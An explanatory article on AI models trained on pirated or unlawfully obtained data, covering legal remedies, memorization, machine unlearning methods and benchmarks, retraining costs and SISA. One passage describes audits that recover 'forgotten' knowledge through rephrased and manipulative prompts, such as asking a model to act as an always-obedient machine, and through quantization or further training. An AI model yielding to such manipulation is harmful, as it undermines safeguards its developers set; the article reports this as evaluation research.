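# Wrongfully acquired training data: whether its benefits may be kept, and which remedies work

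## What the remedies are and what a model keeps of its training data

Wrongfully acquired training data, or *tainted data*, is text, images or other material that an AI developer pirated, got by deception, scraped unlawfully or had no right to possess, and used to train a model. The developer can delete the data at any time, but the model still works without it. The debate is therefore mostly about whether the developer may keep the model, on what terms, and whether the data's influence can be removed from it. Doctors, judges and regulators faced versions of this problem long before AI, with research data, seized evidence and the profits of fraud.

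OpenAI deleted pirated books from its training data but kept a model trained on them. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, a website that gives away unlicensed copies, and the company made two training datasets from such books, Books1 and Books2. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows the copyright suits against AI companies, compiled the later dates from court filings. OpenAI reported in May 2020 that it had trained GPT-3 on both datasets. It stopped training on them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022. OpenAI (2025) told the court in a letter that it had also trained GPT-3.5 on a subset of the data, and the company removed the files before it decided to launch ChatGPT. ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5 when it opened to the public in late 2022. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT had stopped using that model by early 2023, and no model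 on offer in August 2025 had been trained on Library Genesis books.

Whether any of this broke the law is still open. OpenAI maintains that the copying and the training were fair use, an exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed uses. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Sidney Stein, the federal judge hearing the combined suits in Manhattan, accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on November 6, 2026. Later that month, the Authors Guild announced in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) that the written arguments were complete and that a hearing would follow.

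### How text turns into weights

A language model is a very long calculation that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment (a *token*) that could come next. The calculation multiplies and adds using numbers called *weights*, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

Before training the weights are random and the predictions worthless. Training runs through the data piece by piece. At each piece the computer works out the probability p that the current weights give to the token that really comes next, and turns it into an error, L = −ln p. If p is 0.2, the error is 1.61; if p is 0.9, it is 0.11. Then the computer calculates, for every weight w, how the error would change if w were slightly larger, and moves w a small step in the direction that makes the error smaller:

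new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The update for the next piece of text starts from the new weights, and so on through the whole dataset.

Training stores no list of the data used. Each passage slightly adjusts weights that every other passage also adjusts, and the finished model runs on those weights alone, so deleting the training files does not affect it. The developer cannot simply reverse one passage's adjustment, because each step started from weights that earlier passages had shaped. Even the order of the examples affects the result, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) concludes that it is very difficult to determine how any particular piece of data affected a fully trained model.

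A model's weights are also expensive to produce. In *The Deletion Remedy*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) cites estimates of about $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and notes that anyone who has the weights can largely reproduce the model's abilities without paying for the training again.

LaLonde's *Explaining model disgorgement* compares a trained model to a baked cake, in which the butter has spread throughout and can't be taken back out. The comparison fits most of what training does, but a model can reproduce some of its training texts nearly whole.

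### Memorized passages, influence and general ability

*Memorization* means that a model stores a training text or image so fully that someone can reproduce it nearly word for word or pixel for pixel. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured it for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. The researchers took 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters on and repeated the test until the end of the book. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability reached 0.1 percent. This threshold is strict, because even a model that gave every correct token a 90 percent chance would reach only 0.9^50, about half a percent.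 As a control, they tested books that came out after the models' training, and no passages reached the threshold apart from copyright notices and famous quotations.

How much a model memorizes varies widely from book to book. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorized only about 0.6 percent of the sequences in Books3 on average. Yet it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, and 91 percent of the text of the first *Harry Potter* novel lay in passages that it would reproduce with a probability of at least 1 percent. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, the figure was 0.38 percent. So even if a defendant is right that memorization is rare across a collection, the model may have memorized a particular author's book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered long near-verbatim stretches of books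 from some of the models behind commercial chatbots, despite their safeguards.

Much weaker than a stored passage, though sometimes still measurable, is the *influence* of particular data on what a model does. The definition is a comparison between two models:

influence of document d = output of the model trained on everything − output of the model trained on everything except d

Running that comparison for each document would mean training a new model each time, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls typically infeasible, so researchers estimate the result instead. Influence functions, the classic method, use the finished model to calculate how its weights and answers would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. For large language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several findings that these estimates only weakly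 match the actual effects of removing or reweighting documents.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundancy as one of the causes. If ten documents give the date of a battle, the model still answers correctly when any one of them is removed, so each document scores near zero, but the model may no longer know the date when all ten are removed. A developer can therefore truthfully say that removing any single pirated book would barely change the model, but this may not be true of removing a hundred thousand pirated books together.

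The rest of what a model keeps is general ability, such as grammar, common knowledge, and knowing how to summarize a letter or fix a program. No single source accounts for this ability, because thousands of sources taught the same things. Scholars disagree about whether an unlawfully acquired collection as a whole accounts for a noticeable part of it, and the answer can differ from model to model. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that performance depends disproportionately on a small share of high-quality material, such as professional journalism and curated books, which is the kind of material pirates collect. Their argument relies on data-valuation research from 2019, before models of today's size existed. Wilf-Townsend describes the opposite case, in which the unlawful data are neither a large nor an especially valuable part of the dataset and account for little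 of the model's worth.

### The remedies, from mildest to harshest

For decades, according to Wilf-Townsend, the standard response to the unlawful use of data was a fine, the destruction of the data and a promise to behave better. Destroying the data does nothing to the weights. The remedies that courts, regulators and research institutions have tried or proposed for what survives run roughly in this order of severity:

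1. *Payment.* The wrongdoer pays victims or the state and keeps the model. The sum may be damages, a fine or *disgorgement*, a court remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up the gains that the wrong caused. Disgorgement requires *apportionment*, which means working out which share of a gain comes from the wrong and which from lawful work.
2. *Use with acknowledgment.* Others may use the wrongfully obtained knowledge on condition that they state its origin and condemn it. This remedy comes from research ethics.
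3. *Exclusion.* An authority bars the material from a given purpose without necessarily destroying it, as when a judge keeps a piece of evidence from a jury while the police still have it in a drawer.
4. *Unlearning.* The developer changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the *forget set*, the part of the data whose effect is to go. *Exact unlearning* is a procedure whose result is provably the same as training without the forget set; most methods only approximate that, with disputed success.
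5. *Retraining.* The developer trains a new model from the start without the tainted data, at a cost that can approach that of the original. A developer who kept earlier versions of the weights may be able to restart from the last one that precedes the tainted data, as Utsunomiya and colleagues recommend.
6. *Model deletion.* An authority orders the developer to destroy the model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first did this in 2019. Its officials speak of "algorithmic disgorgement", which invites confusion, since LaLonde keeps the word "disgorgement" for taking the effects of bad data out of a model that survives.

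Payment, acknowledgment and exclusion leave the model's weights unchanged, including any memorized passages. Unlearning tries to remove those passages and whatever other influence of the data its methods can find. Retraining on lawful data removes everything that only the tainted data supplied, and the model regains its general ability to the extent that lawful data can teach it. Model deletion also destroys what the lawful data contributed. This is the core of Wilf-Townsend's objection to it, because the FTC's orders are worded to require deleting a model if any fraction of its training data was unlawful.

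This ranking by severity is only rough. A large enough payment can hurt a company more than losing a model, and an order to delete GPT-3.5 today would do OpenAI little harm. Regulators still place deletion at the severe end. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said at a conference in March 2026 that deleting data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took the remark as a sign that the agency may stop using these remedies.

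### Why take the benefit away, and why leave it

The oldest reason for taking away the gain from wrongfully acquired data is that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Deterrence is a related reason, but it requires taking more than the gain when some wrongdoers are not caught. If the law takes back exactly the gain G and catches a fraction q of wrongdoers, they keep (1 − q)G on average. If one in four is caught, that is three quarters of the gain. Utsunomiya and colleagues make a similar argument against rules that require only deleting files. They argue that if the expected penalty is lower than the price of a licence, taking the data becomes the rational choice.

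Complicity concerns people other than the wrongdoer. Anyone who knowingly benefits from a wrong may seem to endorse it, or may encourage the next one. Victims can also suffer continuing harm, since a model that has memorized a private letter can disclose it again, and one that has memorized a novel can keep reproducing it.

One argument against destroying a model is that it wastes something useful. A model that helps doctors read scans does so whatever the source of its data, and destroying it returns nothing to the people whose data went into it. Destruction also harms the model's users and the businesses that built products on it, though they had no part in how the developer got the data.

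These reasons do not all support the same remedy. Removing the gain resolves the objection to profit, and a payment may be enough to do that. Addressing continuing harm requires changing the model, or at least what it can output, however much the developer pays. A frank acknowledgment may resolve a worry about complicity without reducing the model's capabilities.

### Five questions for each case

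The right remedy depends on what the wrongdoer gained, whether anyone can trace that gain to the wrong, whether anyone can remove it, whether an outsider can check the removal, and who bears the burden of the remedy.

A developer's gain can lie outside the model's weights. Utsunomiya and colleagues also count the licence fees that the developer avoided and its head start over rivals who paid or waited. They take the idea of a head start from trade secret law, where courts have temporarily barred defendants from exploiting a lead gained by improper means. OpenAI's gain from Books1 and Books2 might include some of GPT-3's fluency, the unpaid price of the books, and an earlier arrival on the market. Retraining could address the fluency but would not undo the early arrival.

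The weakness of influence estimates matters most for tracing. The cleanest way to measure the tainted data's contribution is to train a second model without that data and compare the two, but this costs as much as retraining the model as a remedy. Without that comparison, a court has to infer the contribution from cruder facts, such as how much of the dataset was tainted and whether the developer could have bought a substitute.

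A *derivative model* is one that a developer makes by training an existing model further or by training a new one on another model's outputs. It can keep a benefit of wrongfully acquired data after the original model is withdrawn, so a remedy meant to remove that benefit has to cover derivative models too. Withdrawing GPT-3.5, for example, would remove the whole benefit only if no later model was derived from it.

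Checking whether unlearning has worked is hard even for experts with full access. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the evaluation of unlearning among the unsolved problems. A test must show that the targeted influence is gone, that the rest of the model still works, and that the change has had no side effects elsewhere. A tester also needs the tainted data, because checking a model for a book requires the book's text. Promptly deleting the files, the most obvious act of contrition, therefore makes later checking harder. OpenAI had to recover Books1 and Books2 before it could hand them to the plaintiffs. Its reasons for deleting them remain confidential under a February 2026 ruling by Judge Stein, summarized in *Privilege Preserved* by the law firm Sterne Kessler.

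A remedy can burden the developer, the people whose data it took, or customers who did nothing wrong. Even successful retraining can burden customers because, as LaLonde notes, the new model may behave differently and no longer fit the products built around the old one. Wilf-Townsend would have judges openly compare these hardships before ordering deletion, ask how culpable the developer was, and consider whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

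## Making a language model forget Harry Potter

In the best-known attempt to remove books from a trained model, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich (October 2023) tried to remove J.K. Rowling's novels from Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, without retraining it from scratch. This took about one hour on a single graphics processor, while Meta's original training took more than 184,000 processor-hours.

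### How the method worked

The simplest idea is to train on the books with the sign of the loss reversed, so that each step lowers the probability of the word that comes next. Eldan and Russinovich found that this gave poor results. When a character introduces himself with "my name is", the next word is "Harry", and penalizing the model for predicting it mostly makes the model worse at using an everyday phrase. In a sentence about Harry's two best friends, the model gives nearly all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" only makes "Hermione" more likely.

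They needed a substitute for each word: the prediction that a model without the books would have made. No such model existed, so they estimated its predictions. They began by training a copy of Llama 2 further on the books, plus a million tokens of machine-written discussion about them. This *reinforced* copy completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing in the prompt mentions Harry Potter. Words whose scores rise in the copy are therefore the ones specific to the books, and the researchers pushed those scores down:

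v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v lists the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the researchers set α to 5. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "them" at 7, and the reinforced copy scores "Ron" at 12 and "them" at 7. The formula cuts "Ron" to 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 and leaves "them" at 7, so "them" becomes the new target.

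This fails when the original model already gives "Ron" such a high score that more training hardly raises it. So the researchers also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books, with a bland replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They ran the original model on the text with these replacements and used its predictions as the baseline in the formula. Finally, they used ordinary training for about 150 steps on the books' original wording, but with the substitute words as the correct answers.

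Anyone who wants to use this method on pirated books must still have the books and first build a model that has learned them more thoroughly than the original.

Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with a "familiarity" score, based on GPT-4's judgments of whether the model's continuations of 300 prompts revealed details of the books. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General ability declined slightly, with the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, falling from 0.440 to 0.414. They also reported leaks. For example, the model still answered "Mudblood" when asked for the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. They published the weights and invited others to look for more leaks.

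### What others found in the published model

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, ran the model on a 2019 iMac and gave it ten prompts. Two of the answers named Harry Potter, and one of those two correctly explained the word "muggle" but credited the books to Terry Pratchett.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) reports a more systematic search. The researchers cut the first four novels into about 1,000 chunks and scored each chunk by how improbable its least expected words were under the original model and under the altered one. In 188 chunks the two scores were within about 15 percent of each other, which suggested that the unlearning had failed there. They gave the altered model the first 200 words of each of those chunks and collected 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated 5.3 percent of the continuations at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the real story.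 The altered model also answered trivia correctly while giving false titles for the books. It placed Gringotts Bank in a "Harry Roper" series by another author, but still said that a dragon guards the vaults.

The most thorough check, by Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found a real but smaller drop in familiarity, of 77 percent. The researchers suspected that the measure overstated the forgetting, because a high score requires the model to produce Harry Potter terms, which the method trains it to avoid. When they used trivia questions instead, the altered model did about as well as the original at choosing between two answers and slightly better on short answers. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the model's internal calculations. On easy questions, the probes did as well on the altered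 model as on the original. The method also reduced the model's familiarity with related subjects, namely English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

When Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, the altered model was still less familiar with the books on average than the original. But it can answer easy questions in at least one of those languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) shows it readily explaining in Russian who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape are.

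Much of this evidence shows that the model can still produce facts about Harry Potter, but not that it learned them from the novels. A model trained on everything except Rowling's books could still name Hogwarts, having learned about it from encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan discussions. Eldan and Russinovich argued that the leaks they found contained only this sort of information. Continuations that follow the plot of a particular page are better evidence that the books' influence survived. Properly separating what a model learned from the novels from what it learned elsewhere requires a model that was never trained on them, and *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses one, ICLM-7B, for comparison.

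### The formal goal

That comparison is also the formal definition of success. Let A be the training procedure, U the unlearning procedure, D the whole dataset and F the forget set. Unlearning is exact if

distribution of U(A(D), F) = distribution of A(D without F)

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data start from different random weights and end in different models, so the definition can't require the unlearned model to equal one particular retrained model. Instead, unlearning must be as likely as retraining to produce any given set of weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, stress that agreement with a retrained model on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

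A looser standard, *certified removal*, allows a small gap. For every set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome may be more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, nearly all methods with such a proof are for models that sort inputs into fixed categories, and they don't carry over easily to models that write text. The methods that developers can afford to run on a large language model mostly come without a guarantee, and their case rests on tests.

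By this definition, the Harry Potter experiment did not aim to undo the use of a dataset. The researchers did not know what was in Llama 2's training data, and they noted that their technique might also erase what the model had learned from Wikipedia. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in a position paper that researchers should call a method "unlearning" only if it aims to match the result of retraining the model without a precisely specified set of data. They would call the removal of a topic or a person "suppression" or "editing". The distinction is useful for tainted data because a developer who pirated a novel has no duty to remove facts that its model could have learned lawfully.

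### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Most of the practical methods descend from the reversed training that Eldan and Russinovich rejected. Its name is *gradient ascent*, and its update is the ordinary training step with the sign changed, applied to text from the forget set:

new w = old w + η · ∂L/∂w

The error L = −ln p now grows at each step, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that really comes next. Each step pushes down that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the model has memorized a passage and gives the next token a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01. Once the model has lost the passage and p is near zero, the push stays close to its maximum of 1. Gradient ascent therefore works slowest on the passages the model has memorized best and hardest on those it has already lost. Since −ln p has no upper limit, the process has no natural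 stopping point.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result *catastrophic collapse*. In their experiments, forgetting improved briefly before the model's general performance dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. A developer can try to stop the process before then, but the right moment varied from case to case without a pattern.

Their own method, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO uses only rejected answers, and these are the texts in the forget set. It minimizes

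L_NPO = (2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted text, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a constant. The resulting update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

When β = 1, NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent, because p equals p₀ and W is 1. W falls to 0.18 when p is a tenth of its original value and to 0.02 when p is a hundredth, so the push weakens as the text becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

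Developers usually add a *retain* term, which is normal training on a sample of the data the model should keep. It protected general ability, as Zhang and colleagues expected, but to their surprise it also improved forgetting. Results got better as they raised the term's weight from 0 to 2 and worse when they raised it to 5. They suggest that the retain term preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the facts, and that a retrained model would also write a fluent wrong answer.

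### Two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE

Researchers can rarely afford to retrain a large model just for comparison. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using invented data. GPT-4 wrote 20 biographical question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. The researchers trained existing models a little further on all 200, then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. The reference model was trained in the same way but without those authors, which takes little computing, and neither model could have learned the facts from any other source.

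TOFU has two scores. For *forget quality*, the researchers take each question about a removed author and divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer. They then use a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two. *Model utility* combines nine scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general knowledge, in an average that falls sharply if any one is low.

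All four methods that Maini and colleagues tried failed, including gradient ascent. With Llama 2 7B, forget quality never rose above 0.01, even when the model had to forget only two authors. With larger forget sets, the models that forgot well became unusable. Zhang and colleagues reported that only NPO with a retain term exceeded a forget quality of 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility when 10 percent of the authors had to be forgotten, and that with some tuning it also passed 0.05 at 50 and 90 percent.

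That is real progress, but on an easy version of the problem. The model learned the invented facts in a short round of extra training at the end, whereas a model learns a famous novel during its main training, from several copies as well as quotations and summaries. Also, finding no difference on one measure does not show that none exists.

*MUSE* (2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its criteria include whether the model still repeats passages word for word, whether it still answers questions about them, whether its outputs reveal that the text was in the training data, and how well it performs on what it should have kept. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts and was told to ask only what a reader could not answer from common knowledge. This partly addresses the Hogwarts problem, since general familiarity with the series should not be enough to answer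 them.

*EvoMU* (2026) reports that on the books, several established methods reduced memorization of the forget set but badly damaged performance on the rest. Its own method also reduced memorization but kept much more of that performance, and on the news articles it substantially reduced the signs that the model had been trained on them. There is still no agreed way to measure unlearning, and *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the choice of measures as long and actively debated.

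### Removed or only hidden

A model can pass such tests because the information is gone, or because the model has stopped producing it under test conditions. Researchers try to tell which by changing the model slightly and testing it again.

One way to recover the removed material is to compress the model's weights. People routinely round weights to fewer digits (*quantization*) so that a model runs on cheaper machines. An unlearning method designed to avoid harming the rest of the model may change each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase the change. If unlearning shifts a weight from 0.314 to 0.309, both values round to 0.3, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Xu and colleagues list quantization among the established ways to recover supposedly forgotten material. A customer who compresses the model to save money may undo the removal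 without noticing.

Another way is to train the model a little further. Lynch and colleagues gave the model that had unlearned Harry Potter 8,000 sentences from the first three novels, about 10 percent of the whole series, and its familiarity with the books came close to that of the original Llama 2. They also tested 800 sentences, about 1 percent. Such results are easy to overread, because the extra sentences teach the model new things as well as reviving old knowledge. Xu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to give the same extra training to a model that never had the forget set, and to count as recovered only what the unlearned model gains beyond what that model gains.

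Prompting alone can be enough to recover supposedly forgotten knowledge. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) audited several unlearned models with rephrased and manipulative questions, including requests that the model act as a machine that always obeys. Models altered by preference-based methods, which include NPO, generally held up better. They gave coherent but changed answers, while the other models' answers showed that something was missing.

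### Methods and audits in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to act on the model's internal workings. RMU alters the weights so that text from the forget set produces a meaningless internal signal, while other text produces the same signal as before. PISCES finds the internal features that represent a concept and edits only those. In tests on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, it damaged related knowledge less than competing methods, and its edits held up better under further training, though it can miss parts of the concept that its tool for finding features does not isolate. LAU alternates between attacking the model to recover the forgotten knowledge and training it to resist the attack. This protects against attacks like those used in training, but perhaps not against others.

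The ranking of unlearning methods depends on which measures are counted. Xu and colleagues describe OpenUnlearning, a comparison that ran several methods under the same conditions on TOFU. RMU suppressed the forget set more strongly than SimNPO, a relative of NPO, but lost general ability, and SimNPO came out ahead overall. GradDiff suppressed the forget set so strongly that the model behaved differently from one that had never seen the text. An outsider can notice that difference and infer what was removed, so GradDiff scored badly on privacy. When the comparison left out privacy, the ranking of GradDiff and the other methods reversed.

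Unlearning also has to cover data stored outside the model's weights, because many chatbots now look things up in stored documents and keep notes on earlier conversations. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which auditors planted invented secrets in the stored histories of an assistant running on Google's Gemma 3 12B. After the auditors deleted the original entries but left the automatic summaries, they could still extract 20 percent of the secrets from the worst-affected store. Rewriting the summaries reduced this to 11 percent, and only purging both stores, or blanking out the secrets in them, reduced it to zero. A company that makes its model unlearn a pirated book but leaves the book in a search index has the same problem.

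The survey covers research up to August 25, 2026, and the field stands roughly as follows. Methods have become much better at reducing what a model reveals while preserving its other abilities. Passing a set of tests supports a claim of removal only for the prompts, attacks and later changes that the tests covered, and no method that only adjusts a finished large language model has been shown to match retraining.

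### Removing data and preventing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues that the word "unlearning" covers two goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. *Removal* means that particular training data no longer affect the weights. *Suppression* means that the model, or the product around it, does not produce certain outputs.

Suppressing a model's outputs leaves the data's influence in the weights, as the probes showed in the Harry Potter model. Removing the data, in turn, may not suppress the outputs. A developer can retrain without a person's phone number and still have a model that produces the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The paper's clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him because some personal photographs in the training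 data happened to show the character. To prevent this by removal alone, a developer would have to decide which photographs, costumes and toys count as Mickey Mouse, and removing too many would discard much harmless data. Suppression can even depend on keeping the knowledge, since a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognize Spiderman.

The same paper also contains much of the case for accepting suppression instead of removal. Suppression would probably not satisfy a law that requires a developer to remove a piece of training data, but some laws regulate what a model outputs. In the closest comparable US copyright cases, courts have accepted intermediate copying as fair use when its purpose was to make new works. They are less likely to excuse an output that closely resembles the original. If a court finds the training lawful, only the infringing outputs remain wrongful, and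 a good filter may block most of them. A court could also consider that a passage appears only after elaborate and unusual prompting.

Filters are imperfect even for this purpose, because no program can calculate whether two works are "substantially similar" in the legal sense. A company that keeps its model's weights private can apply a filter to every user, but once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the filter.

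When training data was wrongfully acquired, suppression can reduce the continuing harm to an author whose pages a chatbot would otherwise reproduce, but the developer still benefits from having trained on them.

### Why inspecting a model cannot prove that data was never used

Outsiders can sometimes confirm a suspicion that a model was trained on a particular book. If a model recites long stretches of an obscure novel, the novel or a copy of its text was almost certainly in the training data. Failure to recite it is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because a model can train on a book and retain hardly any of its wording. Statistical tests called *membership inference* look for subtler traces, such as unusual confidence on a particular text, but developers can optimize a model to pass them. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it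 All?*, point out that some unlearning methods specifically minimize membership inference scores.

A harder test has been proposed, based on one used in cryptography. A tester receives either an unlearned model or a model retrained without the forget set, and must guess which it is. Unlearning succeeds if no efficient procedure beats chance by more than a negligible margin. All four unlearning methods tested this way, on small image classifiers, failed. The test can expose poor unlearning, but it is hard to use in a dispute because the tester needs the original model, the data and a retrained model for comparison. A developer that had a retrained model could use that one instead. Giving a tester this access is also risky, because someone who has the model from before and after unlearning can sometimes reconstruct the deleted data from the difference.

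There is a deeper obstacle, which researchers call *forgeability*. Each training step uses a small batch of examples and moves the weights by the average of their adjustments. A developer that trained on a pirated book can search its lawful data for other batches with the same or nearly the same average adjustment, and write those into the training log instead. The false log leads to the same or nearly the same weights as the true one. If two training histories can produce the same model, examining the model cannot establish which one happened. Maini and colleagues cite a proof that in some situations an auditor cannot verify unlearning even with a record of every intermediate state of the weights.

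Records can still show what a model was trained on when inspecting the model cannot, provided that the developer makes them during training. A useful record would list every source, how the developer obtained it, a digital fingerprint of each file, and the order in which training used the files. It would also include copies of the weights saved at intervals. An auditor could start from one saved copy, rerun the logged batches and check whether the result matches the next copy. If the developer had deposited the fingerprints and the planned order with a third party before training began, it could not swap in more convenient files afterwards. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so an auditor would have to check a sample.

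The record would need to continue after training. Xu and colleagues' steps for handling a removal request include tracing everything derived from the target data, updating the copies and testing again after later changes. They say that without this record, nobody can claim to have found every place the data went.

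## Retraining without the disputed data

If a developer trains a new model from random weights, using only data it had a right to use, the disputed data has no influence on that model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore treat retraining as the baseline that any method using less compute has to match. They also describe the new training run as a certificate, to the person whose data was dropped, that the data was removed. Inspecting the weights cannot show which data went into them, so the certificate is reliable only if the developer is honest, which Bourtoule and colleagues assume.

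Retraining also works only as well as the developer's list of what to leave out. A model retrained without a pirated library can still learn a novel from a web page where a fan pasted the text.

Bourtoule and colleagues reject *differential privacy* as a substitute for retraining. The technique adds noise during training so that no single document can change the model by more than a set amount. They object that this amount is never zero, since a model that no document could influence would learn nothing. The Amazon paper *AI Model Disgorgement* adds that the protection covers only small parts of a dataset, and that removing large groups of documents remains a challenge. Differential privacy would therefore do more for one novelist than for the owners of a hundred thousand pirated books.

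### What a training run costs

The cost of retraining a small model is modest. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) report in *FlexOlmo* that they trained a model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens in three days, using 512 Nvidia H100 processors. That is about 37,000 processor-hours, or roughly $92,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour.

Many small models now train on far more text than that. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 8B used 36 trillion tokens. If computation grows in proportion to the number of weights and the amount of text, repeating that run would take about 1.5 million processor-hours. It would cost around $3.8 million and take about four months on the same 512 processors.

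Outsiders mostly have to guess what retraining the largest models would cost. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, but those models date from 2023, and developers seldom publish the cost of a training run for newer ones. At the same assumed price, and with 20,000 processors, those sums would buy about nine weeks and a little over five months of computing, respectively. The developer would then have to repeat the later stages of training and the safety tests, all while using processors it had reserved for its next model.

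Few companies would retrain an old model. Most would leave the disputed data out of the next one, which they were going to train anyway, so the extra computing would cost almost nothing. The new model would lack whatever it would have learned from that data. An order to withdraw the current model immediately would cost a company much more, because it would have nothing to sell until the replacement was ready.

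### SISA: splitting the data in advance

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), that reduces the computation needed for later deletions. The developer divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each, with no exchange of information between the models. The system answers a question by taking a vote or an average of all the models' predictions. If someone withdraws a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

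Suppose there are 20 shards and one person withdraws one document. The developer retrains one model on a twentieth of the data, which costs about 5 percent of a full retraining. If several people withdraw documents at the same time, and the documents lie in random shards, the expected share of the work to repeat is

share = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

where S is the number of shards and K the number of withdrawn documents. The fraction (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a given shard contains none of them.

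| Documents withdrawn | Share of full retraining, with 20 shards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 500,000 | 100% |

Half a million pirated books spread across 20 shards would put about 25,000 in each, so the developer would have to retrain all 20 models and would save nothing. The saving mostly disappears once the withdrawn documents outnumber the shards three to one, which is also the limit Bourtoule and colleagues found in their experiments. They were considering removal requests from individual users, and cited evidence that these concern around one item in a million.

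The "sliced" part of the method reduces retraining a little further. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in stages and stores a copy of the weights before each stage. It can restart from the last copy stored before the withdrawn document was added. On average this reduces the work on that shard by at most a third, since many documents are added in the early stages.

A developer could instead put all the risky material in one shard and drop that shard if a court objects. *AI Model Disgorgement* says this would cost almost nothing, but warns that a model trained on a single kind of text would be strongly biased towards it and might damage the combined system. The developer would also have to decide before training which data might be unlawful, and one who already suspected that a library was pirated could have avoided the problem at lower cost by not downloading it.

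SISA also makes the models less accurate, because each one learns from a fraction of the data. On two simple tasks, predicting shopping behavior and reading house numbers, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and deletions ran 4.6 and 2.5 times faster than full retraining, respectively. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, deletions ran only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures shrank this loss considerably, but that model has to be free of tainted data too.

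For a large language model, the method would replace one model with 20 weaker ones, all of which would run for every answer. Research on the method has so far used much smaller systems. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still tests it on image classifiers.

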